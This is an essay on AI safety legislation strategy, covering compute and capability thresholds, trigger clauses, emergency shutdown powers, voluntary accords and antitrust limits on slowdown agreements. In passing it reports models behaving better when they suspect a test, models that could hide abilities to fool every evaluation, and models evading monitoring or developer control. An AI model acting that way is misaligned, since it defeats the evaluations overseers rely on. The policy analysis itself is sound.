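One commenter replied that advocates can push for modest rules and talk about extinction at the same time, and that doing so will introduce them to the people they need for later laws. Another assumed that a slow takeoff has an 80% chance, and that imperfect regulation has a 50% chance of working in a slow takeoff and none in a fast one. Imperfect regulation then has a 40% chance of working overall, compared with 5% for a more radical strategy, which has the same chance in either kind of takeoff. On those figures, imperfect regulation would be the better choice even if it left the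 radical strategy no chance of working. That conclusion changes only if the chance of a slow takeoff is below 10%, which is roughly what the post's author seemed to believe.

The deception argument applies less to the bills of 2026 than to the campaigns it was aimed at. The FRONTIER Act lists a model evading its developer's control among the catastrophic risks, so legislators who vote for it will know what its supporters fear. Suhas Subramanyam, one of its sponsors, called it "only the first step" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Saying so at the start makes it easier to return for a stronger law. The worry about racing has held up better. After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the White House ordered a voluntary programme, led by the National Security Agency, to test how well new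 models can attack computer systems. The testing is sensible for defence, but it also lets an intelligence agency learn which models would make the best weapons.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, prefers a modest law for the opposite reason, that a strong one would do too much damage. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, observes that many new members want heavy regulation but that their bills must survive the veto of an administration that favours light regulation. He sees a chance for a law that addresses the central concerns without sacrificing innovation. This is plausible as a prediction about 2027, and people who want far more than Cato does could vote for the same bill. But the administration has not always favoured light regulation. It pulled Fable 5 from the market in June, and officials had considered making companies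 get approval before releasing their most capable models. Advocates who start by asking only for what they think the president will accept may ask for less than he actually would.

### When to take the modest law

A simple comparison shows how much blocking a modest law can do before it becomes a mistake. Let b be the good it does before a strong law could arrive, m the good it does afterwards if no strong law follows, and S the good a strong law would do in that later period. Let q₀ be the chance of a strong law if advocates wait, and q₁ the chance if they pass the modest one first. The modest law is the better choice if

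b + (1 − q₁) × m > (q₀ − q₁) × S

If b is 1, m is 2 and S is 10 (all invented values), and waiting gives a 40% chance of a strong law, the modest law is worth passing unless it cuts that chance below 12.5%. It could greatly reduce the chance of a strong law and still be the better choice, because waiting usually ends with no law at all. But if preemption removes state rules before any federal ones replace them, so that b is −1, the modest law is a mistake even if it only lowers the chance of a strong law from 40% to 37%.

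On a short timeline, the strong law arrives too late to have any effect, so only b is left. An advocate who expects AI to take over its own research in 2027 or 2028 should therefore support almost any law that adds a usable power immediately and removes none, and oppose one that suspends state rules for a year while an agency drafts its own. How easy the law will be to amend in 2035 hardly matters to this advocate, but it matters a great deal to one with a long timeline, who can accept a slow start but should insist on an end date for preemption, or at least on states' freedom to go further.

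Few advocates are sure enough of their timeline to want only one of these protections, and a bill can include both. A revised FRONTIER Act could use a simple trigger clause to keep state duties in force until the federal ones begin, and could let preemption expire after a few years unless Congress renews it. With both changes, the bill would be worth passing in 2027 under nearly any forecast. If Republicans refuse both, people who expect AI in the late 2030s or later could reasonably wait until 2029, because states can keep legislating in the meantime. For people who expect it sooner, rejecting the bill would mean relying on three state laws and whatever states add in 2027, so they should be willing to give up preemption's end date in exchange for keeping state rules in force through the first year, before the federal duties begin.

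## Laws written for sudden jumps in capability

A law that Congress passes in 2027 may have to govern models that didn't exist when it voted. Amending the law after every jump in capability would mean going through the same legislative delay each time. Drafters have four main ways to avoid this. They can make duties begin automatically once AI passes some test, let an agency update the rules, give officials emergency powers, or build up the staff and information that any later decision will need.

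### Trigger clauses

A trigger clause takes effect only when a stated condition is met. Legislators decide in advance what the clause will require, so its duties begin without another vote. Such a clause can also win over members who doubt that AI will become dangerous, because they expect it never to apply.

American unemployment insurance has had a trigger for extending benefits since 1970. When the share of a state's insured workers claiming benefits passes a set level, people there who have used up their benefits can get extra weeks of payments. But few states reached that level in the recession of 1990 and 1991, partly because a smaller share of the unemployed were claiming benefits than when Congress chose the measure. Congress had to pass an emergency programme, and in 1992 it let states use the ordinary unemployment rate as the trigger instead.

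Holden Karnofsky popularised the idea in AI policy in 2024 as "if-then commitments". If a model can do a specified dangerous thing, its developer must have specified protections in place or delay the model. *Coordinated Pausing* had already described a scheme in which developers would pause together based on the results of dangerous-capability tests. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that companies should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

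Leading companies wrote such commitments into their safety policies, and SB 53 makes large developers publish the thresholds they use. But each company still chooses its own "if" and decides whether it has come true. After the Hugging Face hack, several outside experts thought OpenAI's models might have crossed the company's own "critical" level, at which it had promised to pause development until it had better controls. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that OpenAI had not confirmed whether they had. The company locked away the research model involved, and Sam Altman said the hack had forced it to pause training. This resembled the promised response, but nobody outside the company could tell whether the commitment required it or when it should end.

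### The 10²⁶ threshold

The three state laws use a trigger that leaves less room for argument. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data) trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) by the developer. New York and Illinois use the same number. A developer can estimate the total before training starts, and an inspector could check it against the company's records of how many chips it used and for how long. However, *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim, 2024) had recommended that regulators keep updating such thresholds and use other measures alongside them.

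When California's legislature passed SB 53 in September 2025, it had reason to expect that the law's threshold of 10²⁶ operations would catch the next generation of models. Anthropic had said in a note posted by Willison (2025) that March that its Sonnet 3.7 fell below that figure but that future models would be much bigger. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year also fell below it, including some that advanced the frontier. Better algorithms had produced much of the improvement that people expected to come from more computing.

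Press accounts of the disclosure don't name the models. Smaller ones such as Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 are the most likely to fall outside the laws, but if some of the models advanced the frontier, at least one is probably from the Mythos, Fable or Opus lines. The legal compute count could also differ from Anthropic's. If Anthropic left out some later reinforcement learning, a few of these models might still be over the threshold. But SB 53 doesn't mention the compute used to make synthetic training data. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* describes this as one of several methods that raise capability but often aren't included in the legal count.

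SB 53 doesn't require a developer to publish a safety report when it releases a model trained with less than the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, or to report accidents involving that model. A company that has trained even one model above the threshold remains a frontier developer, so Anthropic may still have to publish a safety plan, but the plan has to cover only its frontier models. A new company that kept every training run below the threshold would have no obligations under the law. Kaplan thinks a developer might soon be able to stay at the frontier with training runs that small.

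Anthropic has argued since June for a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, the number in the EU AI Act. But a lower threshold also covers a larger number of ordinary models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. The investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, objected in October to a federal bill that Anthropic had drafted around that number. He said the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Adding a second test based on a company's revenue or research spending would answer most of his objection, because it would exempt start-ups whatever they trained. The law would still miss efficient models trained with fewer operations than the threshold.

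### Measuring capability instead

The obvious fix is to base the trigger on what a model can do. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. A lower loss means a better model. Loss summarizes a broad range of abilities in one number, and a developer knows it before reinforcement learning begins. Pachocki intended companies to adopt the limits themselves, but a statute could use the same measure.

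Kaplan replied with OpenAI's own losses, set beside scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A law that blocked models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, even though o3 scored 12 points higher. The large gains from GPT-4o to o3 came from reinforcement learning, which barely shows up in the loss. A legislature also couldn't set one threshold for every company, because each measures loss on its own data and in its own units, as Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*.

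Loss is also easy to manipulate. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of Kaplan's article, lists ways to make the loss look worse without weakening the finished model, such as changing how training winds down. Customers never see the loss, so a company gives up almost nothing by doing this. A company would have to sell a worse product or lie to lower its score on a capability index.

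Kaplan also fears that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models, which he suspects is less safe. Among four recent Claude models, the smallest had the worst score for misaligned behaviour (3.19) and the largest had the best (2.67). But the largest was also the most aware that it might be in a test, so it may have behaved better because it suspected one. Kaplan works for a competitor of Pachocki's company. The evidence for his safety argument is thin, and the argument is much weaker than the one he makes about o3 and GPT-4.5.

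A statute that specified a capability score would also have to specify how much computing the model may use during the test. The UK's AI Security Institute found in *More compute, more capability* that this amount affects a model's measured ability and even the apparent speed of progress. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter most for automating AI research are also becoming harder to measure as they improve.

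According to 凤凰网, an internal Anthropic model from September scored 181.8, higher than the 179.4 of Fable 5.2, the strongest model the company had released by early December. A law triggered only by a model's release would have missed the internal model while Anthropic's researchers could already have been using it.

Kaplan would track several measures, including a capability index, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. A statute's duties could take effect when any one of these passed a limit. Suppose each of three tests misses a dangerous model 30% of the time and wrongly flags a harmless one 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three miss a dangerous model only 2.7% of the time, but at least one flags a harmless model 27% of the time. That many false alarms are worth accepting if the trigger only starts an audit, but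 not if it halts the company. The errors won't be fully independent, since a model that hides its abilities could fool every test at once.

### Letting an agency move the line

Whichever measure a law uses, someone will have to revise it. The EU AI Act lets the European Commission change the 10²⁵ threshold without new legislation, and lets it designate a model that falls below the threshold but is just as capable. Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. *AI Worker Protection*, a proposed California ballot initiative, would go further and have a commission define a "Frontier Capability Threshold" by regulation.

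Drug enforcement shows how fast delegation can work. Since 1984 the US attorney general has been able to ban a new synthetic drug temporarily, 30 days after giving notice. Chemists responded by making slight changes to their molecules, and officials had to repeat the process for each new version. In 2018 they banned a whole class of drugs related to fentanyl, and Congress made that ban permanent in 2025. AI developers who kept their training runs just below a legal limit would pose much the same problem, and an agency with power over only one narrowly defined measure would always lag behind them.

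Agencies can also fail to act, as CIRCIA's late reporting rule showed, or their leaders may not want to. Courts may stop them too. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2024, federal judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, so Congress would have to explicitly give an agency the power to lower a threshold.

Drafters can guard against an agency failing to act by making the threshold fall automatically unless officials decide otherwise. If the computing needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, a limit of 10²⁶ operations set in 2025 would need to fall to about 1.1 × 10²⁵ by 2027 to catch equally capable models. On that assumption, Anthropic's proposed limit of 10²⁵ would make up for roughly two years of progress and would soon be out of date.

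### Emergency powers

An official with emergency powers can act against a danger that no trigger or rule covers. The federal government already uses some of these powers. It used export controls against Fable 5, then made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. Nolan says these interventions have few rules and little transparency.

California may soon be able to order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous AI model in an emergency. In November, a report that Governor Newsom had commissioned recommended this power, along with one to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successor without human input (Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026)). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's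 AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

Presidents have often stretched emergency laws well beyond their purpose. In 2025 President Trump used a 1977 law on foreign emergencies to impose tariffs on imports from most countries. The Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that the law did not allow this, but by then importers had been paying the tariffs for most of a year. Emergencies are also hard to end. The one President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 is still in force, and Congress can end an emergency against a president's wishes only with enough votes to override a veto.

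A power to halt AI models is open to abuse. A president could stop the model of a company whose leaders had criticised him and leave its rival's alone, or lift the order in return for private access to the model. An early false alarm could also make officials reluctant to act a second time. If companies learn that reporting an accident leads to a shutdown, they will report fewer accidents.

Suppose a halting power raises the chance of avoiding AI takeover, S in the earlier formula S × V, from 80% to 84%. The power would still be a mistake if the risk of abuse lowered V, the value of the future without a takeover, by more than about 4.8%. People who fear a government entrenching itself with AI could easily believe the loss would be that large.

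But refusing to legislate doesn't remove the danger, since the administration has already used powers that Congress wrote for other purposes to halt models. The better protection is a narrow power that lasts weeks, requires published reasons and quick court review, and can be renewed repeatedly only with legislators' consent. The FRONTIER Act's 90-day renewals would be safer with that last condition. Drafters can also limit the power too much. Anthropic promised to revise its own draft bill in October after safety advocates complained that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

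### Building the capacity to act

Triggers, agencies and emergency orders all depend on somebody in government knowing what AI companies have built. Laws can help government learn this through incident reports, whistleblower protections, technical staff and ways to check companies' claims. SB 53 is mostly a law of this kind. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe the dilemma it was meant to ease: acting early may entrench bad rules, but waiting may leave people unprotected. The law makes companies produce evidence about the risks, which legislators can use to write better rules later.

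Laws that bring information to light, such as whistleblower protections, suit sudden jumps in capability because their drafters don't have to guess which capability will arrive next. A whistleblower can report a danger that nobody foresaw. These laws are also useful on any timeline, but they only help if someone has the power and the will to act on the information.

Companies also control what outsiders see, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment showed. Anthropic now plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams (Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*). The evaluators would track how much research AI does, how well people oversee its actions, and how the company allocates its computing power. A law could require such access and stop a company from withdrawing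 it after bad news. Anthropic disagrees with Google and OpenAI over a Massachusetts Senate proposal that would require independent assessments of catastrophic risk every four months, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack, employees of the leading AI companies asked governments to build this capacity on a much larger scale. In their statement, "Pacing the Frontier", they ask Washington to back international work on the technical and governance tools the world would need to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they do not ask anyone to slow down now.

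The statement had 1,134 signatories that day, 267 of them anonymous, according to the copy of the list in akrolsmir (2026), *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,224 soon afterwards. The signatories included Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety work at Google DeepMind. Dean Ball, who worries a lot about premature rules and now works at OpenAI, also signed. Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counts about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff among the signatories, and almost no one from Elon Musk's xAI.

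Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its wording and that he had talked to White House officials about the need to pace AI (Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*). Meta was divided. Its chief scientist signed the statement on the same day that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, attacked rival companies for talk "overwhelmingly filled with doom."

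The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* collects the main objections. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American companies slowed down. The former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky pointed out that the signatories run these companies and "could just stop." Others suspected large companies of trying to keep out smaller rivals.

Catalini's question is a reason to develop ways of verifying an agreement, which the statement calls for. Sinofsky's point is stronger, though a company that stops alone may only let a less careful one take the lead. In late November, Anthropic showed that smaller steps are possible by delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. The suspicion about rivals applies more to particular bills than to the statement, which proposes no licence or threshold.

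Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, criticised the statement as too vague. He thought readers could take "emerging risks" to mean today's hacking incidents, when many signatories feared human extinction, and he doubted that security measures could contain an AI that was rapidly improving itself. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was vague but thought this was necessary to get so many signatures. The vagueness also caused a practical problem, because the statement doesn't specify which tools to build first. More than four months later, two signatories, Pachocki and Kaplan, were still debating what to measure.

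### Plan A and California's SB 27

The AI Futures Project has published much more specific proposals. In July it followed *AI 2027* with *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*, which is a recommendation rather than a forecast. In the scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 by agreeing to ban runaway self-improvement and verifying each other's compliance. They use the decade to make AI safe, spread power over it more widely and keep their decisions reversible. Even with the delay, the economy roughly doubles each year, and by the mid-2030s only 8% of Americans still have paid jobs, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

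Plan A offers little to an advocate who needs a law next year, because it depends on a treaty. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that the American government in the scenario acts only after several shocks. In August the Plan A group also wrote in favour of two domestic regulations that a single legislature could impose. One caps the share of a company's computing that goes into frontier AI research. The other is a deployment lag, a waiting period before a company may use a new model in that research.

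On 7 December, California State Senator Josh Becker put both a cap and a lag into a bill, SB 27. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, support the bill strongly and disclose that they advised one of its sponsoring organisations. From 1 April 2027, the bill would cover companies that had spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and had trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations. The cap would slow research immediately. The lag would matter most once AI did the research, because companies would have to wait before using each new model to help build the next. From July 2027, California's emergency services office could impose further limits on the rate of progress. The bill combines a trigger with delegation to an agency, but leaves the size of the cap and the length of the lag blank.

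A companion bill, AB 1, would strengthen SB 53 by lowering its threshold to 10²⁵, placing outside evaluators inside companies and adding an emergency shutdown power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, endorses both bills, but says he would not have endorsed a bill like SB 27 a year ago, for fear that officials would implement it badly or too aggressively. He changed his mind because he thinks AI could be improving itself within a year.

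Lifland and colleagues are optimistic about the mechanisms but worry about the threshold. Neither the cap nor the lag covers models trained with 10²⁵ operations or fewer, so a company could do its research with smaller ones. They think algorithms may already be improving fast enough for a new model below the threshold to beat the older, larger models that a lag of several months would allow. If so, SB 27 would have the same flaw as SB 53 before it took effect. They recommend removing or revising the exemption.

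They also fear the bill would come too late. Kokotajlo's median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher is May 2027, a month after the cap would begin. The cap could begin in April only if the bill passed as an urgency measure, which takes two-thirds of each chamber. Independent checks of companies' computing reports would not begin until October 2028, and the regulator could not audit the reports before then. At best, they think, the bill might gain about a year, which others could use for safety research or for a federal or international agreement.

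## Acting without a new statute

The last step of the pessimistic argument is that people who expect short timelines should work on something other than legislation. This step depends on how much the alternatives can achieve. The main alternatives are executive orders, rules and lawsuits under existing law, voluntary commitments by groups of companies, and individual companies' own policies.

| Route | Time to take effect | Whether it binds companies | How easily it can be undone | Who can influence it |
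|---|---|---|---|---|
| New federal statute | Usually years, but weeks in an emergency | Yes | Congress must pass another law, or a court must strike it down | Members of both parties, the president, organised groups |
| New state statute | About one to two years from introduction | Yes, if they do business in the state | The state can repeal it, a court can strike it down, or Congress can override it | The governor, legislators, organised groups |
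| Executive order | Days to months | Only where an existing statute allows | The next president can revoke it in a day | The president's advisers, allies and donors |
| Rule or lawsuit under existing law | The same day to several years | Yes, within the limits of the old statute | The agency can withdraw it, or a court can block it | Agency officials, attorneys general, companies |
| Voluntary commitment | Weeks to months | No | A company can stop complying | Chief executives, the White House |
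| Company policy | Days to months | Only if another law makes it enforceable | The company can rewrite it | Executives, employees, investors, customers |

The faster routes are generally easier to abandon, but this matters less if timelines are short. A measure that lasts 15 months could cover all of 2027, though it does almost nothing about a danger in 2040.

### Executive orders

An executive order is a president's instruction to federal officials, and it can put duties on companies only where Congress has already given the president that power. President Biden's order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industry and national defence, to make developers report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations and the results of their safety tests. Officials had 90 days to start collecting the reports. SB 53's duties also began about three months after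 it was signed, but passing it took two years of work in the legislature.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office, and needed no vote or hearing to do so. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule to put the reporting on a regular schedule but had not finished it, so the reporting duty ended less than 15 months after Biden created it. The government still kept its AI testing office, now called CAISI, and three states copied the order's 10²⁶ threshold into their laws.

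This weakness matters less to someone who expects AI to take over its own research by the end of 2027, because Trump will still be president then. Their difficulty is getting him to sign a useful order. On 2 June 2026 he signed an order that led to a voluntary framework for reviewing the most capable models. Three months later the framework was still confidential, which made it hard for advocates to improve, and ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked him to publish it.

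### New rules under old laws

Officials can move quickly and still bind companies if an existing statute gives them enough power. Chinese AI developers had been getting around American export controls by using advanced Nvidia chips in data centres outside China. On 19 November 2026 a Commerce Department rule began requiring licences for chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as an interim final rule, which takes effect before officials have addressed public comments. The department could issue the rule this way because the export control law that Congress passed in 2018 exempts it from the usual rulemaking procedure.

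Losing this access entirely could slow a developer more than any AI safety statute has. The Business Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects such a loss to double the gap between its major releases to a year or more.

But a later administration can withdraw such a rule as quickly as this one issued it. In January 2025 the Biden administration published rules for a worldwide AI chip licensing system, and in May the Trump administration dropped them two days before companies had to comply. In early December 2026 Congress was considering stricter chip controls for its annual defence bill. Putting the controls in a statute would make it harder for a president to trade them away in negotiations with China.

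Old laws also cover only what their drafters had in mind, unless officials interpret them broadly. Export controls apply to goods and technology that foreigners might obtain, so the administration could use them to force Fable 5 off the market in June. But they offer no obvious way to make an American company test a model before using it in its own research. California's lawsuit against OpenAI is limited by its timing, since it came four months after the hack and can mostly punish or restrain conduct that has already caused trouble.

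### The White House Accord

President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, 70 days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which makes the Grok models. Trump called the one-page document "morally binding" (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). It commits the companies to four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. They also promised to work to keep their AI from hacking or entering computer systems in unintended ways (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

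The accord had no deadlines until the companies met the White House's AI task force on 3 December. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, gives the dates they agreed. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will introduce technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by that date.

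If the companies keep to this schedule, their auditors will be in place a year before Illinois's audit requirement begins. For someone who expects short AI timelines, that year could matter more than any other difference between the accord and the state law. But the auditors have no deadline for completing an audit, as *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out. The companies will set the minimum standards themselves, and they face no penalty for missing a deadline. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord.

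Ordinary campaigners have little access to this process, while the companies' executives have much better access. Greg Brockman, who represented OpenAI at the September meeting, had given $25 million with his wife in 2025 to a political committee that supports Trump. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force, and its vice chairs include Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal antitrust agencies. When the task force began work in October, it had 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and was meant to prevent overregulation, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026).

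Earlier voluntary commitments have a mixed record. In July 2023 seven companies made a set of safety promises to the Biden White House, and others joined later. Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored the companies' conduct against those promises in 2025. The average score was about half of the available points, and most companies scored zero on protecting their models from theft. The scoring relied on public information, so some companies may have done more than they disclosed. Other agreements were narrower. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI evaluate early versions of their models before release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. These agreements are easier to check because CAISI knows whether it has received a model.

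### Company policy

A company can change its own conduct faster than anyone else can. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators, whom he compared to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks. Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators by November, and no legislature could have required this in two months.

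Amodei argues for company policy on the grounds that good practices spread without coercion. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top" and thinks people underestimate it because it happens out of sight. That also makes the claim hard for outsiders to check, and Amodei heads a company that benefits from the reputation. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf observes that Anthropic is winning the commercial race that Amodei wants to slow down, and objects to leaving the pace of AI to industry.

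Competition can also weaken companies' safety policies. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework so that it could relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable protections. A commitment with that exception is weakest when several companies are racing, which is when it would be most useful.

California's SB 53 has made companies' safety plans somewhat harder to abandon. A large developer that materially changes its plan must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, and it can be penalized for breaking the plan it has published. Because campaigners got this law passed, an employee who persuades a large developer to strengthen its plan now creates a duty that California can enforce, though the developer can still weaken the plan later if it publishes its reasons.

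Amodei's November essay outlines federal legislation that would include mandatory audits, embedded evaluators and limits on how fast AI may improve itself. He describes Anthropic's voluntary measures as first steps towards following such a law before it exists, not as a replacement for it.

### The state sponsors' appeal

Legislators who have passed bills have also turned to the companies. In a joint statement on 3 September 2026, Bores and the other sponsors of the three state laws appealed for an agreed pacing framework, writing that coordinated efforts of this kind were "likely the only mechanisms capable of preventing such a catastrophe."

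Coming from the sponsors of three safety laws, that statement suggests what they think those laws can't do. None of the laws lets a state tell a company to train its next model more slowly. They also apply to each company separately, while the danger the sponsors describe comes from a race in which no company wants to fall behind. In September, only California's law was in force.

The appeal is therefore some evidence for the fifth step, because people who know how to pass an AI law thought companies could act sooner. It is weaker evidence that the sponsors regard legislation as a poor use of time, because they also called for strong government action, and asking companies for help took little effort. Three months later, another California senator introduced SB 27, which would legally require some of the restraint they had requested.

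### Whether rivals may agree to slow down

An agreement like the one the sponsors wanted may be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A company may delay a model on its own, but it takes a legal risk if it agrees with its rivals that they will all delay.

Amodei's September essay proposed that AI companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits on unchecked progress. He acknowledged the antitrust problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law. OpenAI's policy chief then confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

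On 18 September four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI business. They argue that an agreement to improve products more slowly gives subscribers less for their money. The complaint describes an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public" and contains no leaked documents, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). The plaintiffs treat Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew of the risk, and the decision to go ahead without one as proof of intent. They want an injunction and three times their losses. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) adds that the plaintiffs do not object to companies slowing down individually or asking the government for regulation.

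The suit may well fail, because praising a rival's essay does not amount to agreeing to its terms, and companies can work together on safety without promising to delay anything. But even a weak case can discourage cooperation, because company lawyers will advise executives to say less to one another while it is pending. The suit could also make the sponsors' framework harder to negotiate, since the companies would have to write down exactly what they had agreed.

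Few people in Washington want to grant the waiver. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would exempt the companies from antitrust law. Ferguson questioned whether companies that ask for both regulation and exemptions are sincere, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that by October the companies had approached both Congress and regulators, and that the administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

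Antitrust specialists are less hostile to cooperation but no keener on a special exemption. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of experts about an exemption. Most opposed one but thought guidance from the antitrust agencies would help. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety to justify standards that reduced competition. Another cited a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that price competition would endanger the public.

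Guidance would help with technical work, such as sharing the results of safety tests, but it would do much less for an agreement to slow down. An agency can promise not to sue, but that doesn't stop private plaintiffs, such as those who brought the September suit. Real protection has to come from a statute. The Defense Production Act already gives companies an antitrust defence when they carry out a government-sponsored voluntary agreement, as medical suppliers did during the pandemic. An administration that accuses AI companies of trying to shut out competitors is unlikely to sponsor such an agreement. A state could also protect them under a doctrine the Supreme Court established in 1943, but it would need a clear state policy of limiting competition and officials who actively supervised the result, and a public statement from five legislators provides neither.

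For AI companies, lobbying together for a limit on the pace of research is legally much safer than agreeing on one themselves. Since 1961 the Supreme Court has held that competitors may jointly ask for a law even if it would reduce competition between them. And if a statute capped every company's research, the companies would not need an agreement with each other.

### Commitments made under threat

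The accord might never have existed without the possibility of a law. When the companies signed it, more than 100 House Democrats had demanded action, and Democrats were expected to gain power in the election five weeks later. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought slowing AI development would be good. The accord refers to future "laws or regulations", and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force. The deadlines came one month after Democrats won both chambers.

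The timing doesn't show whether pressure from Congress led the companies to act. By 29 September the House was in recess, and no federal bill was close to passing. The companies may have been responding to the hacks, to customers or to a president who wanted a ceremony. The task force didn't exist until October, which could explain why the deadlines took until December. Amodei had also committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators before the accord, and he has commercial reasons to make such commitments whatever Congress does.

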